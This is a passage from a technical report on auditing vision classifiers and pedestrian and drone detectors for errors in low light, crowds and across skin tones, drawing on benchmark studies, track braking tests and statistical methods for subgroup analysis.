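The good result for darkness is weaker than it looks. A more detailed analysis in the same work lists darkness as a weakness of both the Vision Transformer and ResNet-50. The effect of darkness also varied by class. The Vision Transformer coped with dark pictures of ships, but darkness was more than twice as common among its errors on snakes and household goods as in those classes overall. The overall result is also imprecise, because there were only 123 dark images. If a model with a 16% error rate got 20 of them wrong, its error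 ratio would be about 1, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.5. For the same model, 13 errors in the 41 images with multiple objects would give a ratio of 2, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.9. Agreement among hundreds of models doesn't add much precision, because they were all tested on the same 41 images.

Labelling each image with only one factor also hides combinations, since a dark picture with a half-hidden object counts as either dark or blocked, but not both.

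The labels were useful for checking a remedy's side effects. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 repeatedly while varying how strongly they altered the brightness and colour of the training images. Stronger alterations made the network more robust to dark images and unusual colours, but less robust to unusual poses. An auditor should therefore measure every subgroup again after a classifier is retrained to fix its errors at night.

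### What newer models do

In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) used the same labels to compare 84 versions of CLIP with 127 conventional ImageNet models. CLIP learns to match images with captions and can then name objects without further training. A better model tends to do better on every factor, so Tu and colleagues checked whether CLIP's accuracy on a factor was higher than its overall accuracy would predict.

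CLIP's accuracy was higher than predicted for six of ten factors: subcategory, texture, shape, colour, and objects that appeared smaller or larger than usual. It was lower than predicted for unusual poses and partial views, and about the same as other models' for backgrounds. Results also depended on the source of the training data. CLIP models trained on one large web collection coped better with unusual shapes, while those trained on another coped better with unusual poses and backgrounds. The comparison shows that the common weaknesses of 2022 were not fixed properties of neural networks. However, Tu and colleagues left out darkness, brightness, blocked views and multiple objects because they had too few images of each, so the comparison provides no figures for dim light or crowding.

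*The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) varied the colour of the light but not its strength. A CLIP model trained on two billion images correctly named 31.9% of objects both in standard views and under light of varying colour, but only 15.9% when the pose varied.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, can also decline to answer. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tests eight of them, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on questions about clear, partly hidden and fully hidden objects. It scores questions that can be answered from the image separately from those where the right response is "cannot determine". An audit of dark images needs the same separation, because guessing when the picture is black is a different fault from missing a visible person.

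### Pedestrians by day and night

Li and colleagues directly compared pedestrian detection by day and at night, using real photographs. They ran eight published detectors on 8,311 street images from four test sets and calculated the share of labelled adults each one missed.

| Detector | Missed by day | Missed at night | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN | 4.5% | 6.8% | 2 |
| Faster RCNN | 4.5% | 7.3% | 3 |
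| RetinaNet | 12.7% | 19.0% | 6 |
| YOLOX | 10.8% | 17.8% | 7 |
| MGAN | 27.9% | 49.7% | 22 |
| CSP | 28.6% | 63.4% | 35 |
| PRNet | 34.8% | 72.6% | 38 |
| ALFNet | 26.5% | 65.1% | 39 |
| Average | 18.8% | 37.7% | 19 |

The top four are general object detectors and the bottom four were built for pedestrians. The gap ranges from 2 to 39 points, so an average over detectors is a poor estimate for any one system. The detectors differ less in relative terms, as each missed between 1.5 and 2.5 times as many adults at night as by day. Their operating thresholds may explain part of the difference between them, but Li and colleagues didn't measure the false alarms that would show this.

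Most of the day and night images came from different collections, which covered different cities and may have used different cameras. But one American collection included both, and Li and colleagues report results for its pedestrians with a skin-tone label. Among those with lighter skin, the average miss rate rose from 27% by day to 47% at night, so differences between collections can't account for the whole gap.

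Rain affected the detectors just as unevenly, though only 277 images showed it. Faster RCNN missed 4.4% of adults in dry scenes and 4.9% in rain, while MGAN's miss rate rose from 26% to 53%.

The detectors missed children much more often than adults, with average miss rates for children of 41% by day and 63% at night. Li and colleagues suggest that this is probably because children fill smaller boxes. The night figure is imprecise because, judging from the published percentages, only 71 children appeared in the night images. Faster RCNN missed 24 of them, which gives a 95% interval of 24% to 45% for its miss rate.

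These results do not measure crowding, because Li and colleagues labelled only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and with little or no occlusion. The miss rates therefore describe people who should be among the easiest to detect. The CityPersons figures given earlier show how badly detectors handle hidden people, but all CityPersons test images are from daytime. An auditor can't estimate the miss rate in a crowd at night by adding the gap for darkness to the gap for occlusion, because darkness may raise the miss rate more when only a head and shoulder are visible.

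### People at a distance

Banbury and colleagues tested much smaller networks, designed for the cheap processors in devices such as motion-activated lights. The networks only have to decide whether a person is present. The test set has 55,762 images, half of them with people, and the researchers paid for new human labels to replace the automatic ones. They reported the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

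F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score was 0.85 for dark images and 0.82 for bright ones. Distance made a much larger difference, with a score of 0.91 when the person's box filled over 60% of the image and 0.59 when it filled less than 10%.

A comparison with an older training set suggests that some of the distance gap came from a choice about training data. Networks trained on the older set did better on distant people, scoring 0.67, but slightly worse on near ones. The older set counted people who filled as little as 0.5% of an image, whereas the new one by default left out anyone below 5%. More examples of distant people could therefore reduce the gap, but when Banbury and colleagues tried the lower limit, performance in other settings fell disproportionately.

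F1 can differ between two conditions even when the classifier behaves identically in both. A network that detects people in 85% of the images that contain them and raises a false alarm on 15% of empty images has an F1 of 0.85 if half the images contain people, but 0.74 if only a quarter do. Dark and bright images may well differ in how often they contain people, so a three-point difference in F1 is weak evidence that the classifier handles them differently. An auditor should report recall and the false alarm rate separately for each condition.

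### Why lighting and skin tone belong together

The light that reaches a camera from a face depends on how much falls on the skin and how much the skin reflects. If the skin reflects half as much, the camera receives one stop less light. In the simulated camera described earlier, that would reduce the signal-to-noise ratio from 100 to about 71 in full light, which still leaves a clear image. Seven stops darker, it would reduce the ratio from 7.7 to 4.9. A classifier could therefore work equally well on all skin tones by day but fail more often on darker skin at night. An audit that averages over lighting would understate this gap, and one that separates results only by lighting would not show which people the errors affect most.

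Auditors can also make the opposite mistake and attribute to skin tone a gap that lighting causes. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 5% in good light and 25% in dim light, whatever the person's skin tone. If 10% of the images of lighter-skinned people are dim and 40% of those of darker-skinned people are, the overall error rates are 7% and 13%. The six-point gap comes entirely from the lighting, which auditors can discover only by comparing the two groups within each lighting condition.

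For pedestrians, Li and colleagues found no clear interaction between lighting and skin tone. At night the detectors missed 47% of lighter-skinned and 44% of darker-skinned pedestrians on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. The percentages imply that only 119 darker-skinned people appeared at night. The result also may not carry over to faces, because clothes cover most of a pedestrian. Li and colleagues did find an interaction between lighting and gender, though its cause is unknown. The detectors missed men and women equally often by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

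Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) designed the auditing method *CIFA* to examine demographic groups and photographic conditions together. They trained two networks to classify faces as male or female and tested them on three public collections. For two of these, a program estimated illumination from brightness and image quality from sharpness, then sorted the images into low, medium and high groups. They compared accuracy by demographic group, by condition and by combinations of race, age, illumination, image quality and accessories such as glasses.

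The largest gap between overall accuracy and accuracy under the worst combination of conditions appeared when ResNet-50 classified the UTKFace collection. Its accuracy was 92.3% overall, 86.6% under high illumination (the worst single condition) and 65.9% under the worst combination. On FairFace, a collection balanced by race, the corresponding figures were 92.8% overall, 83.4% for low-quality images and 71.7% for the worst combination.

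The combinations are small. The smallest group that gives an accuracy of 65.91% is 44 images, with 29 classified correctly. With 44 images, the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 78%. The 65.91% is also the lowest of many figures, so it probably overstates the failure. Chance alone is still a poor explanation, because a group of 44 with the average error rate would do this badly less than once in a million samples. The failure on UTKFace is very probably real, but its size needs checking on new images. Aslam and colleagues don't name the combination, so a developer could not act on the result.

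They then tried six remedies and repeated the audit. One remedy trains the network to reduce the loss on its worst-performing groups. It cut the gap on UTKFace from 26.4 to 16.7 points, but overall accuracy fell by nearly three points, which accounts for much of the reduction. Reweighting the training images by how rare their group is cut the gap to 18.5 points and slightly improved overall accuracy. No remedy was best on every collection and network.

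Illumination estimates made from a face image depend partly on skin tone, because skin makes up much of the picture. A dark-skinned person in good light may land in the low-illumination group, and a pale person under a weak lamp in the medium one. An audit that uses these groups to compare lighting is then partly comparing skin tones. The camera's exposure settings or a light meter beside the camera would give a more independent measure.

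### When the reference label is wrong

An auditor counts an error whenever the classifier disagrees with the reference label, so a wrong label can make a correct answer count as an error. This distorts comparisons between conditions mainly when wrong labels are more common in some conditions than in others. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked the original ImageNet labels factor by factor against newer labels that allow several correct names per image, and found that the original labels were least accurate on the same factors where models did worst.

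The shared weakness in ImageNet-X has at least two possible explanations. Unusual textures and hidden objects may be difficult for people and networks alike, or the networks may often be right where the label is wrong. The second is especially plausible for pictures with multiple objects, since Tsipras and colleagues found that most of the apparent loss of accuracy on such pictures disappeared when they counted any object present as a correct answer. The labels therefore probably account for some of the shared weakness, and only checking individual errors can show how much.

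A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. With two possible answers and independent mistakes, a classifier with true error rate e, tested against labels of which a share l are wrong, has a measured error rate of

e(1 − l) + l(1 − e)

Suppose the classifier errs on 10% of images both by day and by night, but 2% of the day labels and 10% of the night labels are wrong. The measured error rates would be 11.6% and 18%, so the audit would show a gap of 6.4 percentage points where none exists. When annotators and the classifier overlook the same people, those errors are counted as correct and the measured error rate is too low.

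Relabelling a test set is affordable. Banbury and colleagues paid $7,000 to relabel about 70,000 images, or ten cents each. They estimated that 2.2% of the new labels were wrong, compared with 7.8% in the older dataset. But they based this estimate on 500 images drawn from all conditions together, so the error rate could be higher for dark images. An auditor should estimate label error separately for each condition, starting with those that show the largest accuracy gaps.

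### Conditions that occur together

Even with perfect labels, a difference in error rate between night and day photographs does not prove that darkness caused the errors. Photographs taken at night also differ in weather, clothing, traffic and place. In ImageNet-X, objects that fill the frame are more often cut off at its edge, and unusual subcategories more often have unusual shapes. If one factor in such a pair causes errors, the other will appear to cause them too.

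Auditors can remove part of this by comparing like with like. They divide the images into groups that share another condition, such as the size of the people in them, calculate the gap between night and day within each group, and average the results:

adjusted gap = Σ wₖ × [e(night, group k) − e(day, group k)]

where the weights wₖ are the groups' shares of all images and add up to 1. Suppose a detector misses 40% of small figures and 10% of large ones at any hour, and small figures make up 60% of those seen at night but 30% of those seen by day. The raw miss rates are 28% at night and 19% by day. The adjusted gap is zero, because the detector does equally well at night on people of the same size.

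Choosing what to adjust for requires thinking about causes. Adjusting for people's size in the frame is reasonable because darkness doesn't make them smaller. But darkness makes a camera use longer exposures, which blur moving people, so adjusting for blur would leave some of the harm that darkness does out of the estimate. Adjusting for each further condition also splits the sample into smaller groups with wider intervals, and no adjustment can account for a condition that nobody recorded. To isolate the effect of darkness, an auditor has to change the light while keeping the rest of the scene the same.

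## Experiments that change one condition at a time

An auditor can darken a photograph and run the classifier on both versions. Both show the same people, in the same clothes and at the same distance, so if the classifier finds a cyclist in the original but misses her in the dark copy, the darkening caused the miss. The average change in error over many photographs is the causal effect of the darkening on that set of images. The auditor doesn't have to adjust for traffic, weather or conditions that nobody recorded, because they are the same in both versions.

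Let b be the number of images that the classifier gets right before the change and wrong after it, and c the number it gets wrong before and right after. For n images,

effect on error rate = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In a hypothetical test, a classifier mislabels 20 of 200 images before they are darkened and 44 afterwards. Darkening causes 30 new errors and corrects 6, so the error rate rises by 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of 5.6 points. An auditor comparing separate sets of bright and dark photographs would need about 316 images in each set for the same margin.

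Annotators can also label the bright original, and the labels stay valid for the dark copy. This keeps annotators from overlooking the same people as the detector. But recall on the dark copies then also counts people whom no one could see there, so low recall may reflect lost information as well as a poor detector.

An experiment shows only the causal effect of the alteration that the auditor made. Darkening the pixels of a daytime image does not reproduce all the effects of nightfall, because headlights also come on and cameras change their exposure.

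### Corruption tests

A corruption test applies such alterations to a whole test set. Most later tests follow the format of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from ImageNet's validation images in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They used 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four effects of weather and daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects, such as pixelation and changes in contrast. They asked researchers not to train networks on these corruptions, because they wanted to measure how networks perform on unfamiliar ones. Earlier work had found that training on one kind of blur did not prepare a network for other kinds.

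Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet, an early neural network:

corruption error = (network's error rates summed over the five severities) / (AlexNet's error rates summed over the same severities)

A score of 100% means that a network made as many errors as AlexNet. ResNet-50 scored 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted-glass blur, with an average of 76.7% over all 15 corruptions. On clean images its error rate was 23.9% and AlexNet's was 43.5%, a ratio of 55%, so ResNet-50's advantage was smaller, on average, on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative score, which first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images and so measures only the increase in errors caused by corruption. By that score, robustness had hardly changed between AlexNet and ResNet, which suggests that the newer networks did better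 on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate in general.

ImageNet-C tests noise, brightness and contrast separately, so no single corruption fully imitates a dark photograph. Its average also counts all 15 corruptions equally, although Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. An auditor of a particular camera would need those weights.

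Their companion test, ImageNet-P, changes an image in tiny steps and counts how often the network's answer changes from one frame to the next. An auditor can use the same count on unlabelled footage, because it only compares the network's answers with each other. But the count doesn't measure accuracy, so a detector that reported nothing in any frame would get a perfect score.

### Camera settings as causes

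Besides raising the gain or lengthening the exposure, a photographer in dim light can open the aperture, which leaves less of the scene in focus. Real dark photographs therefore combine noise, motion blur and poor focus, in proportions that depend on the camera's settings. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, argue that an audit should measure the effect of the causes, such as lighting and exposure time, rather than of isolated results such as blur. They define the effect of a factor V on accuracy as

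effect = E[accuracy | do(V = new value)] − E[accuracy | do(V = old value)]

where E is an average and "do" means setting V to that value for every image, rather than picking out the images that happened to have it. Their method estimates this from ordinary images with recorded settings:

1. Draw a graph of the imaging process, with an arrow from each factor to whatever it influences. Lighting, for example, influences exposure time.
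2. Run the classifier on the images and record which answers are right.
3. Work out from the graph which other factors to adjust for, because they could distort the comparison.
4. Fit a model that predicts whether the classifier is right from V and those other factors.
5. For every image, predict the accuracy at the new and old values of V, and average the differences.

This method extends the previous section's adjusted gap between night and day by using a fitted model instead of separate groups. It needs no altered images, but the causal claim now depends on the causal graph being correct.

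Drenkow and colleagues checked the estimates on ten invented imaging processes whose true effects they knew. Each process had five factors, and the severity of one kind of damage could depend on another. They used filters based on ImageNet-C in place of camera settings. The estimates differed from the true effects by less than one percentage point on average, and removing up to four arrows from the assumed graph added less than half a percentage point to the average error. Every factor in these tests was recorded, though, and an unrecorded one, such as a broken street lamp, could bias the estimate much more.

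The same experiment gives a reason to distrust results from single filters. Impulse noise, which looks like scattered specks, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 29.1 points when it was the only damage. In two of the simulated processes, where images also had other kinds of damage, it lowered accuracy by 7.0 and 12.4 points, probably because the network already got many of those images wrong without the noise.

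Drenkow and colleagues varied the lighting, exposure and aperture in scenes rendered with the graphics program Blender. They tested six models that divide a scene into objects. The two best models had similar average scores, but one was less sensitive to most of the settings. A third model's scores hardly changed with any setting but were low under all of them, so an auditor should report sensitivity together with the error rate.

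Some experiments relied on simulation because public photo collections rarely keep enough camera data. The operator of a street camera can avoid this limitation by logging the exposure time and gain of every frame.

### Search-and-rescue detectors in low light

AegisBench, the small open study of drone-based detectors mentioned earlier, is a corruption test with a physical model of low light. Vinaykumar and Kamasani converted each pixel to a value roughly proportional to the light that had reached the camera. They multiplied this value by 0.33, 0.13 or 0.045, equivalent to losing 1.6, 2.9 or 4.5 stops of exposure. They then shifted the colours slightly towards blue, added photon noise and read noise, and converted the result back into an ordinary image. They describe the 4.5-stop loss as a dim dusk exposure rather than darkness.

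The tests used three detectors of different designs: Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them; YOLOv11, which does both in one pass; and RT-DETR, which uses a transformer, a network that relates all parts of an image to one another. One dataset, HERIDAL, has 101 test images of wilderness taken from high altitude, with 337 people in total. The other, SARD, has 862 images of actors playing lost or injured people, with 1,097 people in total. Each detector kept the threshold that had worked best on clean validation images. The table gives each detector's recall.

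| Dataset and detector | Clean | 1.6 stops | 2.9 stops | 4.5 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN | 74.5% | 45.1% | 11.0% | 0% |
| HERIDAL, RT-DETR | 79.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HERIDAL, YOLOv11 | 76.9% | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| SARD, Faster R-CNN | 87.9% | 41.9% | 7.7% | 0% |
| SARD, RT-DETR | 88.8% | 26.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| SARD, YOLOv11 | 89.1% | 18.4% | 0.7% | 0% |

RT-DETR is the best detector on clean HERIDAL images by a small margin, but the worst when the images are darkened by 1.6 stops. A buyer who compared only clean results would not have known this.

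Recall could be zero at a fixed confidence threshold even if the detectors still drew correct boxes, if their confidence was just below the threshold. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore also calculated average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The scores were between 79 and 93 out of 100 on clean images, but none was above 1 at 4.5 stops, so the correct boxes were missing. They also trained YOLOv11 twice more on SARD from different random starting points, and recall at 4.5 stops was zero each time.

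The reported bootstrap interval for recall on HERIDAL and SARD is 0% to 0%, but resampling a set with no successes can only produce more zeros. By the Rule of 3, the true recall could be as high as 0.9% on HERIDAL and 0.3% on SARD. It could be somewhat higher still because people in the same image are not independent, but the difference from 0% would hardly matter to a rescue team.

The noise settings matter more. At 4.5 stops, a pure white pixel keeps 4.5% of its original value, while the read noise has a standard deviation of 2.8% of full scale, so the pixel's signal-to-noise ratio is at most 1.6. In the camera that Feng and Zhou simulated, the same pixel would hold 450 electrons and have a ratio of about 21. AegisBench also leaves the picture dark, whereas most cameras would raise the gain. These differences may explain why Feng and Zhou's colour detector kept 87% of its average precision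 up to three stops of darkening, while the best detector in AegisBench kept only 15% of its recall at 2.9 stops. Vinaykumar and Kamasani do not establish whether the dimming, the noise or the blue shift causes most of the lost recall. Removing each in turn could show which does.

They next tried to remedy this by adding a darkened copy of every image to the SARD training set, at a loss of either 1.6 or 2.9 stops, and training each detector further. At a loss of 4.5 stops, a level absent from training, recall rose from zero to 12.1% for Faster R-CNN, 5.9% for RT-DETR and 18.8% for YOLOv11. YOLOv11's average precision rose to 36.8. Average precision can't exceed the highest recall a detector reaches at any threshold, so YOLOv11 would have found at least about 37% of the people with a low enough threshold, but with more false alarms.

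The side effects differed by detector. Across the 24 corrupted conditions other than low light, average recall rose by 3.7 points for Faster R-CNN but fell by 1.9 for YOLOv11 and 4.3 for RT-DETR. RT-DETR's recall fell by more than three points in 17 of the 24 conditions.

### Why operators don't notice the missed people

In AegisBench, YOLOv11's boxes mostly stayed in place even as it missed more people, so a person watching the video would see little drifting or jumping to suggest that the detector was failing. Vinaykumar and Kamasani measured the overlap (IoU) between the two boxes for each person YOLOv11 found in both the clean and the damaged version of a SARD image. The average IoU stayed between 0.78 and 0.98 across all the corruptions, while recall ranged from 89% down to zero. In low light, the number of people found in both versions fell from 202 at 1.6 stops to 8 at 2.9 stops and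 none at 4.5 stops. The remaining boxes were still on people, so an operator would see fewer and fewer correct detections and then an empty frame.

Sun glare on water had a different effect, at its worst raising Faster R-CNN's false alarms on SARD from 33 to 655 and cutting its precision from 97% to 51%. An operator would notice hundreds of boxes around patches of glare.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest measuring ambient light on the drone and warning operators of likely misses when it falls below the level at which the detector works. The warning doesn't depend on the detector's output, but someone first has to measure recall at different light levels to set the threshold.

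### Adding neighbours

Experiments on crowding add objects to the image. Research on human vision uses "crowding" more narrowly than this report does, to mean that people can fail to recognise an object in the corner of the eye when others are close to it, even if nothing covers it. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017) tested whether neural networks have the same problem. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten even digits, then placed other characters beside the digits without covering them, so the image still contained all the information needed for the right answer.

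Accuracy fell as the neighbours came closer, and two neighbours reduced it more than one. Other handwritten digits generally reduced it more than handwritten letters from various alphabets. Printed letters in decorative typefaces reduced it the most, although they looked least like the targets. About 40% of the pixels in those letters were white, compared with 20% in the handwritten characters, and the researchers concluded that the printed letters' many edges activated more of the network's filters.

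Volokitin and colleagues tested whether pooling contributes to crowding. Pooling is a step in which the network replaces each small patch of an internal map with the largest value in it. If a digit and its neighbour fall in the same patch, the network keeps only the stronger signal. The researchers built versions of one network that pooled early, only at the end or hardly at all, and found that early pooling made crowding worse. But the version with the least pooling did worst on digits without neighbours, because pooling helps a network recognise an object wherever it appears.

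Volokitin and colleagues found that training on crowded images helped only with the arrangement used in training. Networks trained on digits with a neighbour 120 pixels away on each side did well at that spacing. When the distance doubled to 240 pixels, their accuracy fell below their accuracy on isolated digits. The researchers concluded that a network would need training examples of every possible arrangement, which is impractical. A crowding test should therefore vary the spacing, because a retrained detector may pass at one spacing and still fail in a real crowd.

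These networks had only three convolutional layers, so the results show a possible mechanism but not how large its effect is in a modern pedestrian detector. Crowds also hide people from view. The closest test of this in AegisBench is a layer of murky water that covers part of the image at up to 80% opacity. At the highest severity, the water covered about 39% of the image, and recall fell to 33–47% on HERIDAL and 46–50% on SARD. The water hides people regardless of who is beside them, so the result applies to occlusion in general rather than to crowds specifically.

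An auditor can separate the possible causes of a pedestrian detector's misses in crowds by pasting a cut-out person into street photographs at measured distances from someone already there. If the detector loses the original person while the two figures don't touch, the cut-out has affected how the network processes that person. Further losses once the figures overlap may come from hidden body parts or from non-maximum suppression, which the auditor can tell apart by checking whether the person's box existed before the suppression step. Pasting leaves unnatural edges, so the auditor also needs control images with the same cut-out far from anyone else.

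### Braking tests on a track

Physical experiments avoid doubts about image filters. On a test track, engineers can send the same car towards the same dummy at the same speed and change only the dummy's clothes or the lighting. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, tested the automatic emergency braking of three 2023 cars this way. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes runs at 25 miles per hour towards an adult dummy crossing the car's path. The crosswalk was either unlit or lit to 10 lux or 20 lux, and US federal guidance recommends 20 lux. The table shows the average reduction in speed for two of the cars, with low-beam headlights.

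| Car and crosswalk lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in all but one run, when it slowed by 82%. Darkness alone therefore doesn't make stopping in time impossible at this speed.

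Light helped both failing cars when the dummy wore black. Without street lighting, the Honda slowed by 40% with its high beams on but did not slow without them. Neither car slowed at any light level for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs. Drivers recognise a person quickly from the movement of such strips, which is why road workers wear a similar pattern. IIHS suggests the moving strips probably disrupted the cars' systems, although the exact reason is unknown.

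More light did not always help. The Honda slowed by 95% for white clothes at 10 lux but by 62% at 20 lux. IIHS does not give the number of runs behind each average, so this difference could be partly due to chance. The consistent zeros for reflective strips are harder to explain by chance.

An audit that recorded only "day" and "night" would miss the effect of clothing. So would the institute's standard test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. The Honda had earned the second-highest rating, "advanced", in an earlier version of that test at night. The track results also apply to the whole braking system, so outside testers can't tell whether a car failed to slow because its detector missed the dummy or because the software that decides when to brake discarded a correct detection.

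### The US rule on braking at night

In May 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standard for automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at speeds up to 45 miles per hour. Large manufacturers have until September 1, 2029 to comply.

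On November 24, 2026 the agency proposed moving that date to September 1, 2031. The proposal is open for public comment, and the 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts the change, although the headline of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the extension as settled. NHTSA justifies the delay partly by citing preliminary tests in which 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

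Car manufacturers have sued to block the standard, and the case is still pending. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that they called it practically impossible to meet with available technology. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group that considers the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The Subaru's results show that a car already on sale could stop for a pedestrian in the dark at 25 miles per hour. They don't show whether cars can do so at 45, because stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed and the system has to detect the pedestrian from much farther away.

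### Why dark photographs in collections seem easy

The zeros in AegisBench seem to contradict the results from the photo collections in the previous section. In ImageNet-X, most models did relatively well on images labelled "darker", and the small networks that Banbury and colleagues tested scored slightly higher on dark images than on bright ones.

The severity of the darkening is part of the explanation. Banbury and colleagues count an image as dark if its average grey value is below 85. On the same scale, the three levels in AegisBench average about 60, 39 and 30, so even the mildest is well below that limit. The darkened images are also noisy, whereas a photograph with a low average grey value can be clear.

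Photographs in ImageNet are also selected differently from street camera images. People who take photographs use a flash, hold the camera still or try again, and they rarely publish a picture in which nothing is visible. ImageNet includes only those images in which annotators could confirm the object. A street camera records whatever is in front of it, and dark and blurred images are kept. Objects in ImageNet also tend to fill much of the frame, while most people in the drone images have bounding boxes with the same area as a square 32 to 96 pixels wide.

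Both kinds of result can be correct, because they average over different amounts of darkness:

error rate for dark images = Σ (share of dark images at severity s) × (error rate at severity s)

A hypothetical classifier has error rates of 5% when images lose two stops of light, 30% at four stops and 100% at six. If 90% of the dark photographs in a collection are at two stops and the rest at four, the classifier's error rate on them is 7.5%. At a street camera where 40% of the night frames are at two stops, 40% at four and 20% at six, its error rate is 34%. An auditor can find the error rate at each severity by experiment, but has to measure how common each severity is at the place where the system operates.

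### Whether synthetic conditions predict real ones

This calculation assumes that an artificially darkened image is as hard as a real one with the same loss of light, and the evidence for that is thin. Vinaykumar and Kamasani took the 300 darkest images from a collection of real drone photographs, confirmed by eye that each showed dusk or night, and ran their SARD-trained YOLOv11 detector on them. The detector found 2 of 759 people (0.3%), close to the zero it found in images artificially darkened by 4.5 stops.

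The agreement is less persuasive because the real photographs also differ from SARD in showing lit city streets and people at different sizes. The detector might do badly on matching daytime images too. If it found 80% of the people in those images, darkness would be the obvious explanation for the failure at night, but if it found only 5%, most of the failure would come from the change of scene. The researchers didn't run this daytime control, but they name it as the first check to add.

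Extra training on darkened images raised the same detector's recall in the synthetic test but hardly helped in the real night photographs, where the detector found 4 of the 759 people instead of 2. A developer who tested the retraining only on synthetic images would have reported a large improvement that was almost absent in real ones. The change of scene may have hidden some benefit here too, but that possibility isn't evidence that the retraining works at night.

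A filter's settings can also decide the result. In AegisBench, the length of the motion blur depended on image size, so the strongest blur was 100 pixels long in HERIDAL images and 16 in SARD images, although most people in both had boxes in the same size range. Recall under this blur was at most 0.3% on HERIDAL and between 33% and 48% on SARD. The difference in blur relative to the size of a person is enough to explain this gap, without any effect from the drone's altitude. Matching two conditions on a simple image statistic also does not make them equally hard. The heaviest simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast to almost the same level, yet YOLOv11 found 39% of the people on SARD through smoke and 6% through dust.

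Filters that darken the whole picture evenly also do not reproduce effects such as headlights shining on reflective strips, which kept the Honda and the Mazda from reacting to a brightly visible dummy. Such a filter can therefore make a system look safer than it is, while excessive noise or a missing gain adjustment can make it look less safe.

An auditor can test a darkening filter against the system's own camera. With the camera fixed and volunteers standing still, the auditor photographs a scene in normal light and again with the lamps dimmed by, say, two, four and six stops, leaving the camera's automatic settings on. The auditor then uses the filter to darken the normal photograph by the same amounts. If the detector's recall falls at about the same rate in both series, the auditor has some grounds for applying the filter to a large set of daytime footage from that camera. If recall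 falls less in the real dim photographs, the filter probably adds too much noise or applies too little gain. The comparison covers only the lamps, distances and clothes in the test scene, so the volunteers should wear reflective strips in some of the photographs.

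## Algorithms that search for subgroups nobody has labelled

Labelled test sets and controlled experiments can only test conditions that someone has thought of. If a street camera's classifier fails on crowds after dark, nobody will label or simulate those images unless they suspect the problem. Subgroup discovery methods look for such failures in ordinary test images. Most start from the classifier's errors and search for what the misclassified images have in common.

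### The formal problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define the task for a classifier h and n test images. Each image xᵢ has a correct label yᵢ and a predicted label ŷᵢ = h(xᵢ). They assume that the images contain some subgroups that an expert would recognise as meaningful, and that the classifier does worse in each of them than elsewhere by more than a margin ε (10 percentage points of accuracy in their experiments). The search method has no information about these subgroups. It returns candidate groups, and it succeeds if every true subgroup U has a matching candidate V with

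P(image belongs to U | image belongs to V) > β

With β at 0.8, for example, more than 80% of the images in one candidate group must show crowds at night, but the group doesn't have to contain most such images. Ten out of 500 would be enough to reveal the problem, though not to measure it.

A useful group needs a high error rate and a shared property that a person can describe. A high error rate alone is easy to achieve, since the set of all misclassified images has an error rate of 100%. No formula defines what a person can describe, so each method uses a substitute, such as similarity between images, a combination of named conditions or a written sentence.

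### Why grouping the errors is not enough

Looking at the worst errors seldom reveals a pattern. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify faces as male or female and picked out the images with the highest loss, a number that is large when the network is confident and wrong. These images were an unstructured mixture of hidden faces, poor lighting, blur and faces partly outside the frame.

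Clustering the errors might separate poorly lit faces from blurred ones, but it can't show that either condition makes errors more likely. If 70% of a camera's images are taken at night, about 70% of the classifier's errors will be on night images even if darkness has no effect on accuracy. To find out whether a condition matters, the auditor also has to know how often the classifier was right on similar images.

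Another approach is to cluster all the images, usually by their embeddings, with the loss added as one more number. An embedding is the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an image, and similar images have similar embeddings. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding the loss often fails, probably because the other numbers outweigh it. If an embedding has 512 numbers and the loss varies about as much as each of them, the loss accounts for only about 0.2% of the typical squared distance between two images.

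### Domino

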